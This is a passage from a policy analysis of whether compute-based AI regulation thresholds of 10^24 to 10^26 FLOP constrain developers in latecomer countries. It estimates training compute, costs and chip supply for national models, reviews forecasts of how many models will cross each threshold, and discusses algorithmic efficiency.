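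France's Mistral is well behind the American leaders but ahead of the state programmes, so it marks the upper end of this comparison. Upstage's information page compares Solar Open 2 with Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters, all active. A model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP when trained on 13 trillion tokens, fewer than Apertus used. Mistral Large 3 is harder to estimate. Its 41 billion active parameters suggest between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200s, which would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

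In the table, "assumed tokens" marks an estimate based on the range of 8 to 20 trillion tokens. In the chips column, "equal to" marks the number of H100s that could do the same work in 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Model | Country, year | Starting point | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Published or estimated | Share of 10^24 / 10^25 / 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland, 2025 | From scratch | Up to 4,096 GH200 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Published | 670% / 67% / 6.7% |
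| A.X K1 | South Korea, 2026 | From scratch | 1,024 H200, later 1,536 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published, as a budget | 250% / 25% / 2.5% |
| A.X K2 | South Korea, 2026 | From scratch | 512 B200 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Estimated | 160% / 16% / 1.6% |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea, 2026 | Upstage's own Solar Open | About 1,000 H100 and B200 | 1.1 × 10^24 (2.5 × 10^24 with Solar Open) | Estimated | 110% / 11% / 1.1% |
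| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea, 2026 | From scratch | Equal to 580–1,400 H100 | 1.8–4.4 × 10^24 | Estimated, assumed tokens | 180–440% / 18–44% / 1.8–4.4% |
| Sarvam 105B | India, 2026 | From scratch | Equal to 160–420 H100 | 0.5–1.3 × 10^24 | Estimated, assumed tokens and active share | 50–130% / 5–13% / 0.5–1.3% |
| Falcon 180B | UAE, 2023 | From scratch | Up to 4,096 A100 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Estimated | 380% / 38% / 3.8% |
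| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia, 2025 | From scratch | Equal to 70 H100 | 2.2 × 10^23 | Estimated | 22% / 2.2% / 0.2% |
| PLaMo-100B | Japan, 2024 | From scratch | Equal to 390 H100 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Estimated | 120% / 12% / 1.2% |
| SEA-LION 7B | Singapore, 2023 | From scratch | 256 A100 | 4 × 10^22 | Estimated | 4% / 0.4% / 0.04% |
| Latam-GPT | Chile and partners, 2026 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Equal to 140 H100 at most | Up to 4.2 × 10^23 added | Estimated ceiling | 42% / 4.2% / 0.4% at most |
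| Mistral Large 3 | France, 2025 | From scratch | 3,000 H200 | 2–9 × 10^24 | Estimated, assumed tokens or run length | 200–900% / 20–90% / 2–9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France, 2026 | Mistral's own | Equal to 2,000–5,000 H100 | 0.6–1.5 × 10^25 | Estimated, assumed tokens | 610–1,540% / 61–154% / 6–15% |

Whether premise 1 holds depends on the threshold. Every model in the table is below 10^26 by a factor of at least six, so the premise holds today for the Korean and American laws. It also holds at 10^25 for most of the models, though only narrowly for Apertus, and it may be false for Mistral. It fails at 10^24, the limit in the treaty that Scher and co-authors propose, because most of the models that these countries trained from scratch exceed that limit.

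### What the programmes will train next

BharatGen has the largest stated ambition in India. It aims to build models of up to a trillion parameters with funding from the government's IndiaAI Mission. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, however, and if the active share were the same as in A.X K2, about 5%, a trillion-parameter model would have 48 billion. Training it on 8 to 20 trillion tokens would take between 2.3 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above 10^24 but below 10^25.

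Indian developers have already had enough chips to cross 10^25 FLOP. The government allotted Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. One uninterrupted run on all of them would use about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, or 1.4 × 10^25 at 21%, the speed implied by a 90-day Apertus run on 4,096 chips. Sarvam divided its time among several models and experiments, as nearly every developer does, and its largest model probably used less than a tenth of that compute.

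The UAE's chip supply is a better guide to whether it could cross the thresholds than any particular model. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42. The GB300 belongs to the same generation as the B200. At the average speed that SK Telecom got from its B200s, 35,000 chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and a tenth of them would perform about 1.4 × 10^25. Much of this capacity will serve customers who want to run models, not train them, so these figures are not a forecast of training runs. With these chips, the UAE could still cross 10^25 whenever it chose to, and could cross 10^26 if it gave up nearly all other uses of them for three months.

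In the third stage of South Korea's sovereign AI competition, the government intends to give each of the three remaining teams about 1,000 B200s for six months, up from 768, according to 서울신문's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). A team that spent all six months on a single training run at SK Telecom's average speed would reach 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a speed 25% higher would take it over 10^25. In practice, a team would use some of the chips for experiments, so the final model's total would probably be lower.

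LG wants to keep scaling up. After the August result, Lim Woo-hyung, who co-heads its AI research institute, said that small models alone could not close the gap with the global technology companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

The second plan is an order of magnitude larger. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) describes a state-backed project, due to begin in 2027, to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. The government expects to provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the B200, and participating companies must match its investment. The project would pool these resources because companies in the existing competition said they could not reach the frontier otherwise.

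At SK Telecom's B200 speed, 10,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take about 220 days. If the newer chips were two and a half times as fast in practice, which is plausible for a new generation, they would reach 10^26 in 90 days. The companies' matching funds could shorten the time further.

Judged by the models listed here, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Japan, India and the Latin American project are therefore far below both 10^25 and 10^26. India's planned trillion-parameter model would bring it closer but would not cross either threshold. Switzerland is already near the EU's threshold of 10^25, Mistral is near or over it, and the three Korean teams could reach it by early 2027. The UAE has access to enough chips to cross it. South Korea is the only latecomer here planning a model that would clearly cross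 10^25 and might cross 10^26, the threshold in its own AI Basic Act. The ministry that would receive the safety reports on that model is also arranging the state's 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) equity stake in the project to build it.

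## Money, chips and electricity as limits on latecomers

South Korea is unusual among latecomers in planning a model that would clearly exceed 10^25 FLOP. Most developing countries have no large training programme. A threshold constrains them only if they would otherwise train above it, which depends first on what such a run costs.

### The price of crossing a threshold

A developer can rent chips for the length of a run or buy a cluster. The rental estimate below again assumes 40% utilisation and $1.80 per chip-hour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The purchase estimate scales this down to $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

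| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s running for 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Rent at $1.80 an hour | $12 million | $124 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $100–160 million | $1–1.6 billion |
| Electricity supply | 4–6 MW | 42–58 MW |

These figures are rough. At 60% utilisation the rent for 10^26 FLOP falls to $83 million, and at 20% it rises to about $250 million. Each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $69 million to the rent. A buyer of new chips would pay more per chip but need fewer, about 25,000 for 10^26 FLOP at the speed SK Telecom got from its B200s.

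Salaries, data, experiments and failed runs add to the rental bill. If they tripled it, a programme would cost about $37 million at 10^25 FLOP and $370 million at 10^26. The second figure is in line with *Sovereign by necessity?*, which puts training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What governments could pay

Some developing countries have that much money. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for five years of the IndiaAI Mission, including roughly $550 million for computing. Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 totals about 23 billion reais ($4 billion), with about $1 billion of it for infrastructure and AI development. Either government could pay for a 10^25 programme out of these sums. A 10^26 programme would take two-thirds of India's computing budget, or more than a third of the $1 billion in Brazil's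 plan.

Even Pakistan, which has a GDP of $408 billion, could in principle raise $370 million, less than 0.1% of a year's output. But it would have to take the money from something else, and the model would probably be worse than ones it could download for free. In an economy of $10 billion, the same programme would cost 3.7% of GDP, which is hardly conceivable. International help would make little difference. Latif (2026), in *What the India AI summit taught us*, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. The whole fund would pay for eight programmes at 10^26 FLOP.

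Money alone doesn't secure everything a programme needs. A country can rent chips for 90 days much more easily than it can replace skilled people who leave. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes how skilled people, firms and investors gather in the same few places and make each other more productive, which makes it hard for newcomers to match them. In its data, which exclude China, the United States had an average net gain of 197 leading AI researchers and inventors a month between 2011 and 2024, while India had a net loss of about 200 a month.

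Most developing countries would not train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP even if there were no threshold laws. The poorest could not afford it, and many of the others would have little reason to.

### Where the chips are

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, mapped AI computing using the customer websites of nine cloud companies that hold about 70% of the world market. They counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the infrastructure to train models. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* puts the number of countries at 32. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

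The survey covers only the big public clouds, so a country missing from the map may still have some AI chips. It leaves out national supercomputers, like the Swiss one that trained Apertus, and local providers, like India's Yotta, which runs more than 16,000 H100s according to Computer Weekly.

Broader counts, which include data centres with no AI chips, are just as lopsided. The World Bank estimates that in June 2025 high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in co-location data centres, which rent out space to many customers. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries less than 0.1%. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts about 260 data centres in Africa and 4,438 in the United States.

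A country without chips can still train a model by renting computing power abroad. Distance matters little for training, because a delay of a fraction of a second in each instruction makes little difference to a run lasting weeks. Having no domestic data centre is therefore a weaker limit than maps of data centres suggest, as long as foreign suppliers are willing to sell and their governments allow it.

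### Why cheap electricity has not drawn the data centres

Countries with cheap power might hope to get chips another way, by hosting data centres and selling computing abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper from July, tests this with a trade model of 85 countries. Each country can produce computing power up to a capacity limit, at a cost that depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre itself. The costs exclude the effect of energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are. Customers buy wherever the delivered price is lowest.

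Distance and distrust can raise the delivered price above the production cost. Distance makes it more expensive to run a finished model for users, because they notice delays, but it does not add to the cost of training. Distrust adds what Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium, a surcharge that depends on both the buyer's country and the seller's.

Production costs differ by only 12 to 20% between countries, because hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of computing and its price is roughly the same worldwide. Suppose a provider in a country with cheap power can supply a chip-hour for $1.60 and a provider in a rich country needs $1.90. If the customer counts the risk of a sudden change in data rules as a 20% surcharge, the cheaper provider's price is effectively $1.92 and it loses the sale. In the model, distrust between developing-country sellers and rich-country buyers eliminates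 nearly all of the sellers' exports.

Expensive financing can put latecomers at a similar disadvantage. An operator that pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large cloud company has extra costs of about $0.29 per chip-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. This adds $20 million to the cost of a 10^26-operation training run.

Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 MW of data-centre capacity. By the estimates above, that is about enough for one 10^25 run if nothing else used it, and a 10^26 run would need eight to twelve times as much. Among developing countries, most of the foreign investment has gone to Malaysia, India and Brazil, which rank in the middle on cost.

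*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, also finds that the price of electricity is secondary. Its financial model of data centres suggests that the main factor is how soon a new site can get electricity ("time to power").

Lokshin's results depend on some uncertain inputs. In the accompanying *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), he describes the capacity figures as his own estimates, based on industry reports, and the index of grid reliability as partly based on his judgement. The narrow cost spread probably holds, since it follows from the world price of chips. The near-total loss of exports is less certain because it depends on the size of the distrust surcharge. The model explains who can sell computing power, but a country that sells none can still buy it.

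### From poverty to harmlessness

Cai and Guan write that the first barrier to AI governance is "not legal but infrastructural". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restricting downloadable models, similarly argues that a country without specialised hardware cannot train its own large models through national strategy or regulatory change alone.

Most developing countries could not start a training run above 10^25 FLOP today, so a threshold at that level does not yet constrain them. To conclude that it does them no harm, one must also assume that their shortage of money, chips and electricity will last as long as the rule does, and that nobody will change their plans because of the rule before reaching the threshold.

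There is good evidence that shortages can end quickly. On the assumptions used above, Yotta's 16,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The company is on track to roughly double its number of H100s, which would raise that total to about 10^26. Lokshin reports that Armenia is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment. Even if those chips are only as fast as H100s, they could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Neither threshold would rise automatically in the meantime.

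These chips will mostly serve paying customers, and hosting them does not mean the government can use them as it wishes. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government's legal claim over a data centre doesn't necessarily give it control. Its ability to restrict how customers use the chips, for instance, depends on its enforcement power and the company's cooperation. Armenia may therefore host enough chips for a 10^26 run long before any Armenian developer can use them for one.

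The idea that a rule deters investment in advance is plausible but has much less support. An investor deciding in 2026 whether to fund a laboratory might expect it to need a 10^25 run by 2029, and could factor in the cost of the European duties now, while the laboratory is still training at 10^23. The nearest evidence is Lokshin's finding that computing is the tradable sector most sensitive to small policy frictions. But that finding concerns the sale of data-centre services and frictions such as weak data rules and unstable regulation. Threshold laws attach their duties to models, so they need not affect where anyone builds a data centre.

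If thresholds were deterring developers, some models would probably stop just short of them. None of the state-backed models in the previous section does. Apertus comes closest, at two-thirds of 10^25 FLOP. SK Telecom left half its training data unused because it was short of chips and time. The sample is small and excludes laboratories that investors declined to fund, but it suggests that the shortage of chips currently matters more than the law for existing programmes.

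### Adopt or build

If large training runs are a poor use of scarce money, latecomers can use models that others have built. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, favours this for countries with high public debts. David Grigorian, who makes the case there, adds that governments often measure the full budget cost of AI industrial policy badly. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, a related post from the center, looks at procurement. Governments of low- and middle-income countries buy about $5.4 trillion of goods and services a year, so they could greatly improve the quality of AI products by buying well.

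Obstacles to adopting AI are often mundane, such as the price of text messages, which compute thresholds do not affect. The Center for Global Development proposes running chatbots over text messages, because 63% of Africans own a mobile phone but only 37% use the internet. However, one text message can cost as much as 58,775 messages of similar size sent over mobile data.

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, similarly says in the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. The Bank advises them to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions and only later advance towards the frontier. Middle-income countries already accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the Bank's *Strengthening AI foundations* (2025).

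Critics say this creates lasting dependence. In South Africa's Mail & Guardian, the columnist Imran Khalid calls software without control of the hardware "a classic dependency trap", in which every tool used in South Asia earns rent for companies elsewhere. Cornell Policy Review's *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure* adds that the recurring cost of running foreign models leaves less room to develop domestic skills. Cai and Guan want contracts with foreign suppliers to include clauses against lock-in, so that a government can switch providers.

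The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Khalid also thinks that building general language models from scratch is a bad investment for countries short of capital. He would rather have neighbouring countries build shared cloud infrastructure and keep their data at home. He disagrees about who should own the computers, but his plan would not require anyone to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. Sharing would also address the World Bank report's concern that separate national AI industries are prohibitively expensive, particularly for small countries that cannot reach an efficient size.

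The critics have a stronger case about the future. The World Bank itself says that access to other people's models may not last, because of geopolitics and because companies may release fewer open ones. It reports that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020. If access ended, a country that had put all its effort into adoption would have few people able to build a replacement.

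It is hard to say whether adopting AI leads to building it, because few countries have had time to try. The Bank's best example is Malaysia's chip industry, which spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips and making simpler ones before a local firm, SkyeChip, launched the country's first home-grown advanced AI chip in August 2025. If AI models follow the same course, countries that start by adopting AI will first encounter the compute thresholds many years from now, when they try to advance towards the frontier.

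## How growing developers reach a fixed threshold

A latecomer that does build its own models could reach a threshold much sooner. A fixed threshold covers more developers every year because training budgets grow and each dollar buys more computing. Governments could also decide to lower the threshold, but this growth alone is enough to undermine premise 2, that the threshold will stay out of latecomers' reach.

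Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and chips, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and that the computing performance a dollar buys rises about 1.49-fold. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch observes at the frontier. A developer whose budget never rises can still afford a training run about half again as large each year, because computing gets cheaper.

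### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They use Epoch's database of notable models, which includes a model if it is widely cited or used, cost over $1 million to train, set a performance record or has clear historical importance. They fit their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because the database takes some months to catch up with new releases.

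Kumar and Manning first project the total compute available for AI. The database suggests growth of 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply suggests 3.4-fold. They give the second figure three times the weight of the first, a weighting they admit is subjective, and arrive at 4.1-fold. They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

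They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, each tenfold size band receives about ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it took 90% of all training compute, and the next band down took 8.6%. The forecast also depends on the largest run's share of the total, which Kumar and Manning vary, mostly between 5% and 50%.

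Finally, a program draws models at random from each band until the band's compute runs out, and counts those above each threshold. It does this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table shows the median count, with the 90% interval in brackets. The columns for the three fixed thresholds give running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | At least a tenth of the largest run |
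|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column, which uses a frontier-relative threshold, hardly changes because of how the forecast divides up compute. If models ten times larger receive ten times the compute in total, each tenfold size band contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year. A frontier-relative threshold covers only the top band, while a fixed threshold covers every band between itself and the frontier. At fivefold annual growth, the frontier adds a new band about every 17 months. The medians therefore imply 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Most of those 48 would be well behind the frontier, as latecomers' models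 are.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and the actual model counts all fell inside its 90% intervals. For example, the database held 19 models above 10^24 FLOP by 2023, while the method gave a median of 22 and an interval of 13 to 44. This is a fairly weak test, since the forecast uses data from the same years.

The forecast also differs from the number of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that it includes models released only in China, which European rules would not reach, and leaves out companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it. The database also favours prominent models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier. This bias matters more as the frontier moves further above 10^25.

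### How the forecast is faring

Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models would reach 10^25 FLOP did well in its first few months. Their median rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which gives 34 at the middle of the year. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above that level in a list that runs to mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. But Epoch had already counted about 30 when Kumar and Manning published in April, so their forecast was unlikely to be far off by mid-2025.

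Evidence since then is indirect. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months. In late August the European Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named them, and a request doesn't prove that a company has a model above 10^25. But if most of these companies do have one, the number of developers has more than doubled in a little over a year, from the 12 behind the 33 models on Epoch's list.

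Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP looks too high so far. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two models above that level, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The largest run Epoch knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Crowell & Moring counted a handful in 2026, while the low end of the forecast interval for the end of that year is 12. Secrecy could explain part of the gap, because leading developers now publish fewer details of their training.

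Very large runs seem to have come more slowly than the trend implied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a 10^27 run would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 but needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Companies also found that they could improve models more cheaply after pre-training. Josh You did not expect a new 10^27 pre-training run until 2027.

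Growth in the supply of computing has also slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Kumar and Manning's figure of 4.1-fold measures something slightly different, because they assume that a rising share of all suitable chips goes to AI. But if AI compute grew only 2.5-fold a year from 2024 to 2028, it would reach about a seventh of the level they assume.

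Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is lower, at 24. Both forecasts use the same database, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Epoch's conservative scenario is more informative for latecomers. It assumes that investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are complete, and that only three models a year come near the largest run. Even then, 61 models exceed 10^26 by 2030, compared with 528 in the aggressive scenario. A fixed threshold therefore covers many more models over time in every scenario, though the scenarios differ in how quickly the number grows.

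Neither forecast gives the number of developers, which would be more useful here. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the largest scale, and cite xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. Epoch AI has since noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole and may hold a much larger share of it within a few years, which would leave a smaller share for everyone else.

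By mid-2025, five companies outside the United States had already crossed 10^25 FLOP. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and Saudi Aramco accounted for seven of the 33 models. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Mistral had probably crossed the European threshold before it trained the newer models discussed earlier. Aramco's Metabrain used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, some fifty times the training compute of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B. However, Epoch considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three. Six of the seven models are estimated at less than three times the threshold, so any of those six could be below it.

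### When a firm at 10^24 FLOP would cross

Suppose a firm's largest training run at the end of 2026 takes 10^24 FLOP, a little less than SK Telecom's A.X K2. If its runs grow by a factor g each year, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

years = log(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ log(g)

For 10^25 FLOP and threefold growth, that is log(10) ÷ log(3), or 2.1 years.

| Growth each year | Reaches 10^25 | Reaches 10^26 |
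|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (budget stays the same) | 5.8 years, in late 2032 | 11.5 years, in mid-2038 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years, in early 2029 | 4.2 years, in early 2031 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years, in mid-2028 | 2.9 years, in late 2029 |

In practice, a firm trains large models at intervals, so its compute rises in jumps. If it trains one at the end of every year and triples its compute each time, its 2028 run takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its 2029 run takes 2.7 × 10^25. The 2028 run is 10% below the European threshold, so the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data could easily push that model over.

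A firm can cross a threshold and still be far behind the frontier. If the frontier at the end of 2026 is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the firm is 500 times behind. If both then grow fivefold a year, the firm is still 500 times behind when it crosses 10^26. If the firm grows only threefold a year while the frontier grows fivefold, it is more than 4,000 times behind when it crosses. Frontier growth may slow, however. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably in about 2027, and longer runs have supplied roughly a third of past growth. Slower frontier growth would narrow these gaps without changing when the firm crosses the threshold.

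Renting the chips for 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.2 million at the price used earlier. If prices fall in line with chip performance per dollar, the 2029 run costs about $10 million at threefold annual growth in compute and $47 million at fivefold. A firm with serious investors or state support could plausibly pay either amount, though the second is 38 times the cost three years earlier.

In practice, latecomers' compute use grows less smoothly than this. SK Telecom's second model took less compute than its first, while South Korea's planned frontier project could take more than ten times as much as either. A steady growth rate is best treated as an average over several models.

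### What crossing costs

Figures for the cost of compliance are much scarcer than figures for chips. Kumar and Manning warn of "excessive regulatory burdens" on a growing number of developers but do not estimate their cost. The EU's training-data summary is one of the lighter duties, but *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, suggests that about a third of the summaries due were absent when enforcement began. Either cost or a wish to keep training data secret could explain the missing summaries, so they don't show how much of a burden compliance is.

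Defenders of thresholds reply that compliance costs little compared with training, so anyone who can pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run can also pay for the required tests. Whether that is true depends on how much of the compliance cost is fixed, and much of it probably is. A risk management plan takes about as long to write for a small developer as for a large one, and experts who try to provoke dangerous behaviour need similar time with either company's model. The EU also requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Protecting a larger cluster costs more, but a firm that rents its chips leaves part of the work to the cloud company. Incident reporting is the duty most likely to grow with the number of users.

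Fixed costs weigh more on developers with few models. Epoch's mid-2025 list included eight models from OpenAI, two from Mistral and one from Aramco, so OpenAI could spread the cost of one set of safety procedures across more models.

The table below uses two assumed annual costs, $1 million and $5 million, neither of which is a published estimate. The first would pay for about four specialists at $250,000 each, and the second for twenty, or for a smaller team plus outside testers and better security. As before, the training programme costs three times the chip rental. The 2030 columns assume that the programme's cost falls in proportion to gains in chip performance per dollar.

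| Yearly compliance cost | 10^25 in 2026 ($37m programme) | 10^25 in 2030 ($7.5m) | 10^26 in 2026 ($370m) | 10^26 in 2030 ($75m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.7% | 13% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| $5 million | 14% | 67% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

The defenders' reply is therefore convincing at 10^26 but much less so at 10^25. It also weakens each year the threshold stays fixed, because training at a given scale gets cheaper and hiring specialists does not. The 2030 figures are probably too high, since the programme's salary and data costs won't fall as fast as chip prices. If only the rental cost fell, the 10^25 programme would still cost about $27 million in 2030, and $5 million would be 18% of that.

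Crossing the threshold can also make a small increase in training compute expensive. Going from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP adds about $2.5 million in chip rental at 2026 prices, while the European duties would add $5 million a year.

Some developers outside the leading group would find the EU AI Act's duties harder to meet than others would. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. That suggests it finds the duties bearable, although a European company that sells to European customers could hardly avoid them. A public project like Apertus would find them harder. Its developers give the model away, so they have no sales to cover the cost of compliance, and the Act's open-source exemptions end once a model counts as a systemic risk. If a successor to Apertus crossed the threshold, its university consortium would have the same duties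 as OpenAI.

The American laws exempt a small firm that crosses their compute threshold from the heavier duties if its revenue is low enough. But a growing firm reaches the European threshold first. It can avoid the European duties by keeping its model out of the EU, but it would lose customers there, and estimates of staff and testing costs don't include that loss.

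## How algorithmic efficiency changes what a threshold catches

Researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of training compute, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2029 will probably outperform one trained with that much in 2026. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover neither. A regulator who wants to cover every model as capable as today's 10^26 models therefore has a reason to lower the threshold over time. A falling threshold would cover latecomers much sooner than a fixed one, which they would reach only by increasing their own compute.

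### Effective compute and two kinds of progress

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability with current methods and data. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the same result with a quarter of the compute, a 10^25 FLOP run that uses it has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against the old method. Threshold laws count only the 10^25 FLOP actually used.

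For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as its much earlier GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a co-author of the proposed 10^24 FLOP treaty limit, distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that someone has already achieved. It can be measured from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the extent to which better algorithms speed up the leading developers. It is harder to measure because it depends on how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used.

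Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of models that have reached it. Catching up is also the kind of progress that matters for a threshold meant to keep covering an existing capability.

### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting standard collections of text. They started from an equation for a model's prediction error:

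error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

As in the 6ND rule, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The team assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as enlarging N and D by fixed percentages, then looked for the percentages that best explain why newer models beat older ones of the same size. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, roughly a threefold fall each year.

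The 95% interval for the doubling time ran from about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's essay reports a later calculation with updated data that widened the range to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Epoch AI also concedes a serious objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The equation treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, which could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The data also stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

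Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 tests of 179 models. They assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, and its average over three generations of Llama is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year.

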